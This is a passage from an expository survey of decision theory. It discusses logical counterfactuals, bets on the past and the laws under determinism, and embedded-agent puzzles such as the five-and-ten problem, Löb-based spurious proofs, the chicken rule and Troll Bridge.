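Demski also argued that experience might not correct the mistake. He imagined a series of robots with exceptions written into their code. Robot N goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/N of them. Suppose the worlds containing these robots vary widely, and one in ten offers much higher rewards than the real world. By about N = 10, the real robot will probably have considered one of these high-reward worlds. Whenever the real robot has gone right less than a tenth of the time, it notices that the robot in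 that world would now go right, and does the same. It would therefore never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted that he was being loose about how such a robot would reason.

Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require an even stranger assumption. Suppose the robot is trying to maximise some quantity, and going left is obviously the best way. If it goes right anyway, then either going right maximises the quantity after all, the robot is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. A logical counterfactual requires the robot to accept the first explanation, which Taylor finds the hardest to imagine. A robot that intends to go right on the hundredth turn should instead expect to learn that its code is not that of a pure maximiser.

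Demski found the proposal more plausible after this reply, but still expected his objection to defeat it. He seems to be correct, because the objection concerns how much money is on the right, and nothing in Taylor's reply keeps that amount at $5, even though an imperfect maximiser is easier to imagine than a perfect one that chooses the worse option. Taylor later moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism, though without much confidence, partly because policy-dependent source code requires a collection of possible universes instead of one.

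Meulemans and colleagues build a similar inference into their mathematics. If one of their agents considers an act that its policy gives zero probability, it concludes that it must be in a different universe from the actual one. They use a prior probability over the universes their model allows to work out what would happen next. This makes the counterfactual well defined, but the answer depends on the prior. If the prior puts large rewards in universes where agents behave oddly, odd behaviour will look attractive.

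### How similar the other agent should be

An obvious response to Demski is to change as little as possible. One commenter on Taylor's proposal suggested imagining a program A′ that is exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of policy-dependent source code. If the rest of the world also stays as close as possible to reality, going right still pays $5. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would have examined A′ instead of A, so the contents of B would change.

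It is less clear what happens in a prisoner's dilemma between two robots that both run A. If someone had written A′ for one robot, the other might still run A, so only one choice would change, but if both got their code from the same original file, a change to that file would affect both. Leong would put the new procedure into every process that subjunctively depends on the old one, but he leaves open how similar the two procedures must be. As in FDT, the agent still needs to know which processes those are. Taylor warned that an environment could penalize agents for having special cases in their code, and A′ would then do badly for reasons unrelated to the act.

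The smoking lesion problem shows how much the choice of agent can matter. Suppose a non-smoker imagines a smoker who is otherwise as similar to her as possible. With the figures used earlier, that smoker has the same genes and is better off by 10, the value of the pleasure. A typical smoker, however, has an 80% chance of having the lesion and is on average 20 worse off than a typical non-smoker. Both smokers could exist, so she can't choose between them on consistency alone. Taylor expected policy-dependent source code to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent one is as depending on what one does. If that means imagining the typical smoker, the non-smoker will conclude that she is right not to smoke, even though smoking would not have given her the lesion.

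## Does acting otherwise require a different past or broken laws?

If someone had been different enough to choose otherwise, something in the past would have had to make her different. We can keep the past the same by supposing instead that an event broke the laws of nature, but that seems no less strange.

The problem arises if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that any two possible worlds that obey them and match at one time match at all times. Suppose Suzie lives in a world with deterministic laws and is about to lower her hand. Those laws and the state of the world ten million years ago together guarantee that she will. Any possible world where she raises it instead must have a different past or contain an event that breaks one of those laws.

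Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents the puzzle as four plausible claims that can't all be true:

1. If Suzie had raised her hand, no event would have broken a law.
2. If she had raised it, the universe would have begun in the same state.
3. If she had raised it, at least one thing would have been different.
4. If two things would have been true had she raised it, then anything they jointly guarantee would have been true as well.

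If the laws and the starting state would have been the same, along with everything they guarantee, then Suzie would still have lowered her hand and nothing would have been different. Denying the third claim would mean nothing depends on what anyone does, so the main dispute is about the other claims.

### Small miracles and slightly different pasts

Lewis gave up the claim about the laws. On his account, the closest world where Suzie raises her hand matches ours until shortly before she does so. Then a small miracle occurs, such as the firing of a neuron in her brain that doesn't fire in our world. Everything afterwards follows our laws again. The event is a miracle only in the sense that it breaks our world's laws.

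In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), Lewis argued that this doesn't give Suzie the power to break laws of nature, because raising her hand would neither break a law nor cause anything else to break one. She is able to raise her hand, and if she did, some earlier event would have broken a law. That miracle, the neuron firing, would happen before her hand moved, so her act wouldn't cause it.

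The distinction seems sound, but it doesn't remove the conditional "if I raised my hand, an event would have broken a law". That matters to an agent who chooses by such conditionals and has bet money on whether the laws hold.

The philosopher Cian Dorr gave up the claim about the past instead, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016). On his view, if Suzie had raised her hand, the laws would still have held, and the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning of the universe, though perhaps only microscopically. The imagined world is then as consistent as one with a different agent, but the agent's character need not be noticeably different.

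Both views have consequences that sound false. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, object to saying that if you had dropped a cup, the early stages of the Big Bang would have been different. Gallow finds it just as odd to say that our best theories of physics would have been false if you had chosen not to read his paper.

### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used these consequences to argue against CDT in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. In his example, Suzie must raise or lower her hand, and she is certain that determinism is true. She accepts one bet on a proposition P if she raises her hand and another if she lowers it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

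| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

On Lewis's account, the state of the world in 10 million BC would have been the same whichever she did, so the truth of P doesn't vary with her act. If p is her credence in P, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives

- U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

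Raising her hand is better by $9 whatever p is, just as taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. But if Suzie raises her hand, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this in advance. She could win or lose $10 only if something broke the actual laws, and she is certain that nothing does. CDT therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. EDT recommends lowering her hand.

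Some philosophers accept CDT's advice here. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz writes that raising Suzie's hand looks better to him, to the extent that he has an intuition about the case. A friend who knew whether P was true would also prefer the payoffs for raising it, just as the friend who can see into box B would prefer the payoffs for taking both boxes. But a friend who knew that P was true would know that Suzie was about to lower her hand. A few people take both boxes and find the million, but nobody in Suzie's position ever wins $10.

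James Joyce responds to a similar bet by denying that an agent really has a choice if the past and the laws determine her act. If she isn't sure about determinism, she should therefore compare her options only on the assumption that it is false. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment tests this with another bet. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone almost certain of determinism should bet against it, which is hard to accept.

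### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, as Williamson and Sandgren describe it, a scientist is nearly certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She must end her paper by endorsing L or denying it. She values being right at 1 and being wrong at 0, and cares about nothing else.

Suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose L is true and she is going to deny it. If she had endorsed it, L would have been false and her endorsement wrong. So when L is true, both options score 1 if she is going to endorse L and 0 if she is going to deny it.

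The options can differ in value only if L is false. If L would have been false whatever the scientist wrote, denying it is better. So if she is 99% sure of L, then under CDT, denying L scores 0.01 higher than endorsing it. Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition this time, and considers this case the real challenge to CDT.

CDT gives the advice Ahmed wants in both cases if it uses Dorr's counterfactuals. The laws stay fixed, so endorsing L scores 0.99 and denying it scores 0.01. If Suzie had raised her hand, the state of the world in 10 million BC would have led to her raising it, and P would have been false, so she compares losing $1 with winning $1.

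But other bets are a problem for Dorr's view. In a case Gallow adapts from Ahmed, an agent is certain that the universe began in state c. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. Bet A seems obviously better, since she is sure to get $10 from it and only $1 from bet B.

But if she takes A, Dorr's view implies that had she taken B, the universe would have begun differently and she would have won $11. If she takes B, the view implies that she would have won nothing by taking A. Either way, CDT recommends B. Gallow shows that Lewis's view leads to the same bad advice if the bets depend on whether a miracle occurs rather than on how the universe began.

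### Keeping the laws fixed in an impossible world

Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways for CDT to keep the laws fixed. The first is to let the closest world where the scientist denies L be an impossible one. Its past and laws are the same as ours and determine that she endorses L, but she denies it anyway. This requires rejecting the rule that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. They add that, other things being equal, worlds with more impossibilities are further away. The closest world therefore has one small impossibility around the moment of choice, rather than a contradiction that makes everything true.

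Their second repair uses only possible worlds and treats the scientist's claim as "the actual world obeys L". The claim is still about our world when she imagines acting differently, so a miracle in the imagined world doesn't make it false. Someone could design a bet to rule out this reading, so the repair also restricts what counts as a genuine decision problem. With either repair, the scientist should endorse L whenever she thinks it more likely true than false.

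Keeping the laws fixed doesn't help Suzie, because the truth of P still doesn't vary with her act and raising her hand still looks $9 better. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) proposes a separate rule for cases like hers. As Kment describes it, an agent should ignore any outcome of an act if she is certain that the act could lead to it only by breaking the actual laws. Suzie should therefore ignore winning $10 by raising her hand and losing $10 by lowering it, so she should lower it.

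Kment objects that this rule fails when a coin toss is added. Suppose that yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of landing heads, and Suzie doesn't know the result. Raising her hand now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Losing either bet pays nothing.

Either act could lead to winning or losing without breaking a law, so the rule removes nothing. If p is again her credence in P, raising her hand scores 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering it scores 0.6p. Yet if she raises her hand, P is certainly false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which is 40% likely. If she lowers it, P is true and she has a 60% chance of winning.

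In Newcomb's problem, this version of CDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is 99% accurate, because no law rules out a mistake. Sandgren and Williamson hope the theory can recommend two-boxing in every version of the problem, but Solomon doubts that it can in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*. Thebigger difficulty seems to arise when the agent is certain that a wrong prediction would break a law, because she then has to ignore the possibilities of getting $1,001,000 from both boxes and nothing from B alone. The remaining outcomes are $1,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking only B.

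### Keeping both intuitions

Gallow accepts that the past would have been the same and that no event would have broken a law. He rejects the fourth claim, so it doesn't follow that everything the past and the laws jointly guarantee would also have been true.

He does this with structural models like Sjölander's. On his account, a counterfactual about an act is true if a correct causal model makes it true, and a model is correct only if every combination of values for its variables is possible. A model can therefore include both the act and whether a miracle occurs, since any act can happen with or without a miracle. If the act doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, changing the act in the model leaves the laws unbroken. Another model can include the act and the starting state of the universe, and changing the act in that model leaves the starting state the same.

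But no correct model can include all three variables, because the actual starting state and the absence of miracles together guarantee the actual act. Gallow's theory therefore does not determine whether the past and the laws would *both* have been the same.

CDT then recommends bet A both on how the universe began and on whether a miracle occurs. By the same reasoning, it recommends endorsing L. It gives no clear advice about a bet on the past and the laws together. Gallow thinks this is reasonable because a combination of facts can be under someone's control even if neither fact is. Suppose someone leaves a coin untossed. She couldn't have ensured that it landed heads or ensured that it landed tails, but she could have ensured that it landed one way or the other by tossing it.

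In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz raises eleven objections. One concerns Gallow's argument that an agent's act doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, even if the closest worlds where she acts differently all contain one. Gallow also compares worlds where she does the same thing in a slightly different way. Some of these contain miracles and the actual world doesn't, so her act alone doesn't settle whether a miracle occurs.

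Gallow says that without such comparisons, the birth of Jesus would count as enough to determine that the Defenestration of Prague happened in 1618. Schwarz finds this use of closeness puzzling, because the actual world is surely more similar to itself than to a world where its laws fail.

Another objection concerns combined bets. Suppose one deal pays $1 if no event breaks a law and costs $1 otherwise, and a second pays $1 if the universe began in state c and costs $1 otherwise. Gallow would tell an agent who is confident that both conditions hold to accept each deal. Schwarz asks how it could then be unclear whether to accept a single deal equivalent to the pair.

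Gallow replies that it can be rational to bet that a coin won't land heads, and to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet on "neither" if taking the bet involves tossing the coin. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, because Schwarz is asking about a deal that pays the same as the other two deals together. A bet on "neither" never wins, whereas someone who holds both coin bets wins one of them on every toss.

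Ahmed's original bet on the past also seems harder for Gallow to handle than Gallow's adapted version. P specifies only that the state of the world in 10 million BC leads to Suzie lowering her hand, not exactly what that state was. If the nearby worlds contain small miracles, P doesn't vary with her act, and CDT again recommends raising her hand. If they have slightly different pasts instead, P is true whenever she lowers her hand and false whenever she raises it, so by Gallow's test her act seems to influence the past. Gallow says his results don't depend on which kind of nearby world one uses, but the advice about this bet apparently does.

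He doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem in this paper, but his counterfactuals hold the prediction fixed, so they recommend taking both boxes.

### Assuming that each act is possible

Kment thinks an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. He defines an act's "real value" as the value of the outcome in possible worlds where she performs it and the unaffected facts are as they actually are. Under determinism, only the act she will perform has a real value. Since she doesn't know which act that is, she should evaluate each one on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

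If the past and the laws allow Suzie to raise her hand, P is false and she loses $1. If they allow her to lower it, P is true and she wins $1. She should therefore lower it.

Kment's rule usually tells the scientist to endorse L, but not always. Suppose she gives these probabilities to three possibilities:

- 60%: L is true, and the past and the laws determine that she denies it.
- 10%: L is true, and they determine that she endorses it.
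- 30%: L is false, and she could do either.

She is 70% confident in L. But the cases where she could endorse L have a probability of 40%, and L is true in only a quarter of them. The cases where she could deny L have a probability of 90%, and L is false in a third of them. Kment concludes that she should deny L and finds this plausible on reflection. Someone who rejected CDT because it implies that a scientist should deny a theory she believes may not agree.

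In Newcomb's problem, Kment's advice depends on whether the agent thinks the unaffected facts determine her choice. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks B is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that her choice isn't determined, taking only B scores $500,000 and taking both scores $501,000. If she is certain that it is determined, the scores are $990,000 and $11,000, as in EDT.

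Critics find it implausible that the scores should stay the same as her choice goes from 99% to 99.99% predetermined and then jump at 100%. Kment replies that the scores jump there because that is when the assumption that an act is possible becomes strong evidence about the prediction. If past facts make her 99.99% likely to take both boxes, she can still take only B, so assuming that she can gives her no evidence about what is in B.

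An agent who isn't sure whether her choice is determined should use a weighted average of the two sets of scores. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, taking only B is better as long as she gives determination more than about a 0.2% chance. Few people could reasonably give it a lower chance than that, so Kment's theory would usually recommend taking only B.

Kment therefore has to reject the argument that taking both boxes is better whether B is full or empty. He points out that, by the same argument, Suzie should raise her hand, since that pays more whether P is true or false.

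### What a deterministic model leaves open

These theories give different advice even when they start from the same physical facts:

| Theory | Suzie's bet on the past | The scientist's bet on L | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with small miracles | raise her hand | deny | both |
| CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals | lower it | endorse | both, if the prediction would have been the same |
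| CDT with Williamson and Sandgren's repairs | lower it | endorse | both, unless a wrong prediction would break a law |
| CDT with Gallow's counterfactuals | depends on the nearby worlds | endorse | both |
| Kment's theory | lower it | usually endorse | only B if her choice is determined, both if it isn't |
| EDT | lower it | endorse | only B |

According to Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism*, the difficulty arises because an agent controls neither the distant past nor the laws, although together they entail what she does. In a model that includes the complete past and unbroken laws, "if Suzie had raised her hand" is therefore no better defined than Emmy's taking the $5. Making it well defined requires leaving something out of the model or allowing impossible worlds, and determinism doesn't settle which. Data can't settle it either, because all these theories correctly predict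 that everyone in Suzie's position who raises her hand loses $1 and everyone who lowers it wins $1.

Kment's theory can give advice without choosing among these counterfactuals, but only while Suzie thinks both acts might be possible. If she became certain that the past and the laws ruled out raising her hand, the theory would give that act no score.

In everyday decisions, it hardly matters which counterfactual an agent uses. If the dinner guest had brought red wine, it would have gone with the beef whether the choice came from a stray neuron firing or a microscopically different Big Bang. The choice of counterfactual matters when the payoff depends on something that one account changes and another holds fixed, as in Ahmed's bets.

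## What can be inferred from an act the agent will not take?

An agent that can prove it won't perform some act can also prove, by ordinary logic, anything about what happens if it does, including that the result is terrible. This would be harmless if the agent had already chosen well, but an agent that uses such proofs to choose may reject the best act based on a conditional that is true only because it rejects that act.

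Demski and Garrabrant show how this happens in the five-and-ten problem, which is Emmy's choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their agent chooses by searching for proofs about its own program. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), this method is appealing because nobody has to mark where the agent appears in the world or draw the graph that FDT needs. If the world contains copies of the agent, or predictors running its program, some proof will identify them and show what follows from the program's output.

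### How the agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

The example has two programs, A for the agent and U for the world. Each can refer to the other's code.

```
A:  look for a proof of
      (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x > y, return 5
    if the search ends without one, return 10

U:  return 10 if A() = 10
    return 5 if A() = 5
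```

The agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 is better. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. Demski told a reader of *Decision theory*, the 2018 forum version of this material, that someone had once seriously proposed an agent like this.

The arrows are material conditionals, as in one version of counterfactual nonrealism, so every conditional that begins "A() = 10 →" is true if the agent doesn't take the $10.

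The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". If a system can prove that P is true provided P is provable, then it can prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □P → P means that if the system can prove P, then P is true, and one might expect the system to be able to prove this for every P.

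According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Löb's theorem needs sentences that refer to themselves and three rules about provability. The usual proof starts with a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the equivalent sentence "if L is provable, then P" is provable too.
2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable.
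3. From these two results, the system can prove P.
4. We assumed that if P is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to L, so we have now proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, P is true.

To apply this to the agent, let P be "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose the agent's search would find a proof of P.
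2. This proof has x = 5 and y = 0, so A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A doesn't return 10, which makes the second half of P true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this much.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, and P is true of an agent that takes the $5, so the agent can't discover a mistake by thinking longer. More generally, a conditional about an act is a spurious counterfactual if it is provable only because the agent doesn't take that act, and it misleads the agent's choice.

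*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the trick easier to see. Since taking the $10 always pays $10, P can be true only if the agent takes the $5. The program's rule therefore amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, take the $5", even though such a proof is not a reason to take it. The post compares this to an agent choosing between coffee, worth 1, and its own death, worth −100. If the agent's rule is to choose death whenever it can prove that it will, Löb's theorem implies that it will choose death.

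According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice the problem. The post describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. Someone who wanted the agent to fail could give it a spurious proof that would pass the check.

One could instead change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences about themselves. In some of them, whatever one knows is true, so □P → P holds for every P, and Löb's theorem then makes everything provable. The paper offers two logics that avoid the theorem. Using either would block step 6, but an agent that knew in some other way that it would take the $5 would still need a way to work out what taking the $10 would be worth.

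### The length and order of the search

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of a proof, but the agent's search has to end. If it ends too early, the agent finds no proof and takes the $10 by default. The argument works only if the agent searches for long enough, so more time to think makes this agent choose worse. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so the difficulty isn't confined to idealised agents with unlimited time.

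The order of the search matters too. A reader of *Decision theory* asked why the agent couldn't use the same argument to prove that the $10 pays $10 and the $5 pays nothing. Even if that were provable, the agent would take the $10 only if it found no proof favouring the $5, whereas a proof favouring the $5 is enough for it to take the $5. To rule out such a proof, the agent would have to know that its own logic is consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't prove about itself. If a programmer swapped the two options in the search order, Löb's theorem would lead the agent to the $10.

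An agent could avoid this asymmetry by looking for any proof of what both acts pay and acting on the first one it finds. If it checks short proofs first, it will take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But a spurious proof can be shorter than a genuine one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine replacing U with a program that always gives the same results but is much harder to analyse. A genuine proof has to work through that program, while a spurious one can skip most of it, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

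A better rule is to compare the acts by the highest payoff the agent can prove for each, and choose the best. The agent can prove that taking the $10 pays $10, so a spurious proof that it pays nothing no longer matters. A spurious proof also couldn't make the $5 look better than the $10. If the agent proved that taking the $5 paid $1,000, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so its logic would have proved something false. Demski considers this rule a good solution to the five-and-ten problem, but it fails on Troll Bridge, a harder problem described below.

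### Conditioning on an act one won't perform

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't do A, the usual definition of P(B | A) requires dividing zero by zero, so the probability is undefined. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of one, so an agent that knows its own code and follows that theory must be certain of what it will do.

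Even an agent that knows its code perfectly could have faulty hardware, so it is never quite certain what it will do. This makes the conditional probability defined, but not necessarily useful. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably do many other harmful things.

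Suppose going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 10, but a damaged agent goes on to lose 100. An agent that goes right is almost certainly damaged, so the expected payoff given that it goes right is about −90. An agent that reasons from this expectation goes left unless it is damaged, so only damaged agents go right, which is why going right looks so bad. The expectation accurately describes agents that go right, but it misleads an undamaged agent choosing a path.

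Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. An agent that has taken an act twice in a million decisions has only two results to learn from, and both may come from unusual circumstances. Being unsure which problem it faces doesn't help the agent either. If it is 95% confident that it is in the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still succeed within that 95%.

People seem to reason well about acts they will not take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because it concerns the worse option. The formal agents go wrong because they make equally absurd predictions about the better option.

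### Taking any act one has ruled out

One remedy is to prevent the agent from ever proving what it will do. Under the "chicken rule", as soon as an agent proves that it won't perform an act, it performs that act. The name refers to playing chicken with the universe.

With this rule, the agent in the five-and-ten problem can't prove that it won't take the $10 unless its logic is inconsistent. If it found such a proof, it would take the $10, making the conclusion false. The spurious proof relies on ruling out the $10, so it fails. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that, for one class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, only this rule guarantees the best choice.

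The rule has to cover everything the agent can deduce. In Garrabrant's example, an agent's theorem prover misses "I take the $5" but finds "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". If the rule covers only "I take the $5", the agent can still use the longer sentence to complete the spurious argument.

He also describes an agent that ignores proofs about itself but is misled by a proof about its twin. The two run the same code and each choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the $10. Since the twins always match, the agent can prove that its expected payoff is 5 + 5p. But it may also prove, by Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the $5, which makes its expected payoff 5 − 5p. If its program takes the $5 whenever it finds two conflicting formulas, both twins take the $5, so the spurious proof's conclusion turns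 out to be true. Treating only the agent's own choice as open therefore doesn't protect it from a spurious proof about the same program running elsewhere.

### Trying each act now and then

Learning systems usually try each act occasionally so that they have some data about it. An agent might take a random act 1% of the time and record the results. For this to help, the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploratory rounds as a special case and ignore them when making its usual choices. One way to make exploration unpredictable is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of its choice.

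Exploring is dangerous because some acts can't be undone. An agent that tries everything will eventually switch itself off, or press a button that destroys the world if it has one. Garrabrant suggests that an agent could explore extremely rarely and learn from simulated worlds where the random numbers came out differently. But it must then assume that nobody else in its environment is learning from those simulated worlds, which is a large assumption for an agent that is part of the environment.

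Exploration can also give the wrong answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's code, but might overlook an unpredictable, one-off theft. The applicant could then learn from experience that stealing is profitable, even though nobody would hire a guard who stole as a matter of policy.

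Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, tests this weakness in a decision with payoffs. The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* credits the problem to Gary Drescher and a formal model of it to Vladimir Slepnev. The predictor has limited computing power and relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

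The agent therefore works out the prediction before choosing. It assigns probability one to whatever it finds, and conditioning on either act doesn't change that. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better whether B is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this by the same reasoning, so it leaves B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't run the simulation might rely on the predictor's record, take only B and get $1,000,000.

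Exploring doesn't help if the predictor can foresee the agent's usual choice but not its random ones. The contents of B then depend only on the usual choice, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in random trials, as it would if a coin toss decided what was in B. But an agent that reliably takes only B gets $999,000 more per round than one that reliably takes both. A defender of CDT will say the random trials measure the right thing, which is the effect of the choice when the contents of B are fixed.

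The agent could limit its exploration to an early stage of its reasoning that the predictor can follow. But when the agent makes its final choice, it already knows whether it explored. If it didn't, the untaken act again has probability zero, and the agent still can't condition on it.

Some critics regard exploration as a hack when the agent faces a problem only once. Someone choosing between slot machines many times has a good reason to try them all, because she can use what she learns. An agent choosing once between $5 and $10 has no later choice to improve, so it would risk taking the $5 only to give a conditional probability a value. These critics would rather use the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking.

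### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem that agents using the remedies so far fail to solve. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. Sam Eisenstat discovered the results, which began as a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate good counterfactuals from bad ones (*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*).

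In the first version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It chooses the act with the highest provable payoff, the rule that solved the five-and-ten problem. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the agent could cross and collect 10. It reasons as follows instead:

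1. Suppose I cross, and suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. So PA proves two different payoffs for something I do, which makes PA inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

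The agent can also prove that wading yields 0, so it wades. Demski doesn't object to this choice, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the reasoning, because the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

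One commenter thought the argument seemed sane in plain English: crossing would mean I had proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not cross. Demski doesn't find this obvious. A chess player shouldn't reject a promising queen sacrifice on the grounds that only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the rest of the game. The player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether only a bad player would make it.

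In the second version, the agent reasons with probabilities. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and it wades if it gives wading a probability of zero. Otherwise, it chooses the act with the higher expected payoff, and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose the agent has proved that crossing pays −10, and crosses anyway. The expected payoff of −10 can't be its reason for crossing, so the chicken rule must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing pays −10, so it wades.

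The choice is wrong here too. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance that its logic was faulty and that it would be blown up, crossing would have an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But it never makes this calculation, because it is certain that it would be blown up if it crossed. It would refuse to cross even if the payoff from being blown up were only −0.000001. The agent only has to find the proof eventually and accept it; it doesn't need to know every logical truth.

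Random exploration fails for the same reason if the troll counts it as a dumb reason to cross. Demski describes an agent that gradually learns which mathematical claims to believe. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, until it finds the proof and never willingly crosses again. He doesn't give a detailed proof that this happens.

A simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning can avoid the Troll Bridge problem. If it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Among agents that learn about themselves, Troll Bridge is therefore a problem only for those that believe what they can prove. Such agents seem to need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but here the rule makes another bad proof possible.

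### Conditional probability as a primitive

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski tries to solve this problem by treating the agent's conditional beliefs as basic. An agent usually calculates P(B | A) from its other probabilities, but it could instead start with beliefs about what happens given each act. Some philosophers already treat conditional probability as basic when P(A) is zero. Demski's proposal is more radical because a proof that A implies B would no longer force the agent to be certain of B given A, even when P(A) is above zero.

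A basic belief that crossing is worth 10 blocks the argument in Troll Bridge. If the agent had proved that crossing is worth −10 and crossed anyway, it might have crossed because of this belief rather than the chicken rule, and the troll would then have left the bridge alone. The step from "provable" to "true" therefore fails, so the agent never proves that crossing is worth −10. Its basic belief and its ordinary conditional probability can then both give crossing a value of 10.

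Demski wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in real situations. He argues that if they differ, a bookmaker could sell the agent a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. They need to differ only in the hypothetical case where the agent has proved that crossing the bridge is bad.

The difficulty is deciding which basic beliefs are reasonable. One obvious requirement is that the agent's belief about any act it performs must match what happens. But this doesn't constrain its beliefs about acts it never performs. An agent in the five-and-ten problem could therefore make the same mistake without a spurious proof. If it starts out believing that the $10 bill is worth nothing, it will take the $5 every time and never find out otherwise.

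Demski illustrates this with a repeated Newcomb's problem, where the small box holds $1, the large box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. Suppose the agent takes only the large box and gets $10. If it began by thinking that its choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, it will conclude that taking both would have paid $11. It can believe this forever, because nothing it sees on that round is evidence against the belief.

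Demski suggests treating the beliefs as conditional bets, which the bookmaker refunds if the agent doesn't perform the act. If the agent takes only one box, a bet that both boxes would have paid $11 is refunded, so it wins nothing from an untested claim. This version probably still needs the chicken rule, since bets on an act that has no chance of happening would always be refunded. Demski thinks it could still handle the Troll Bridge problem, but he had not worked out a full theory when he wrote the post.

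### Replacing the agent in one situation

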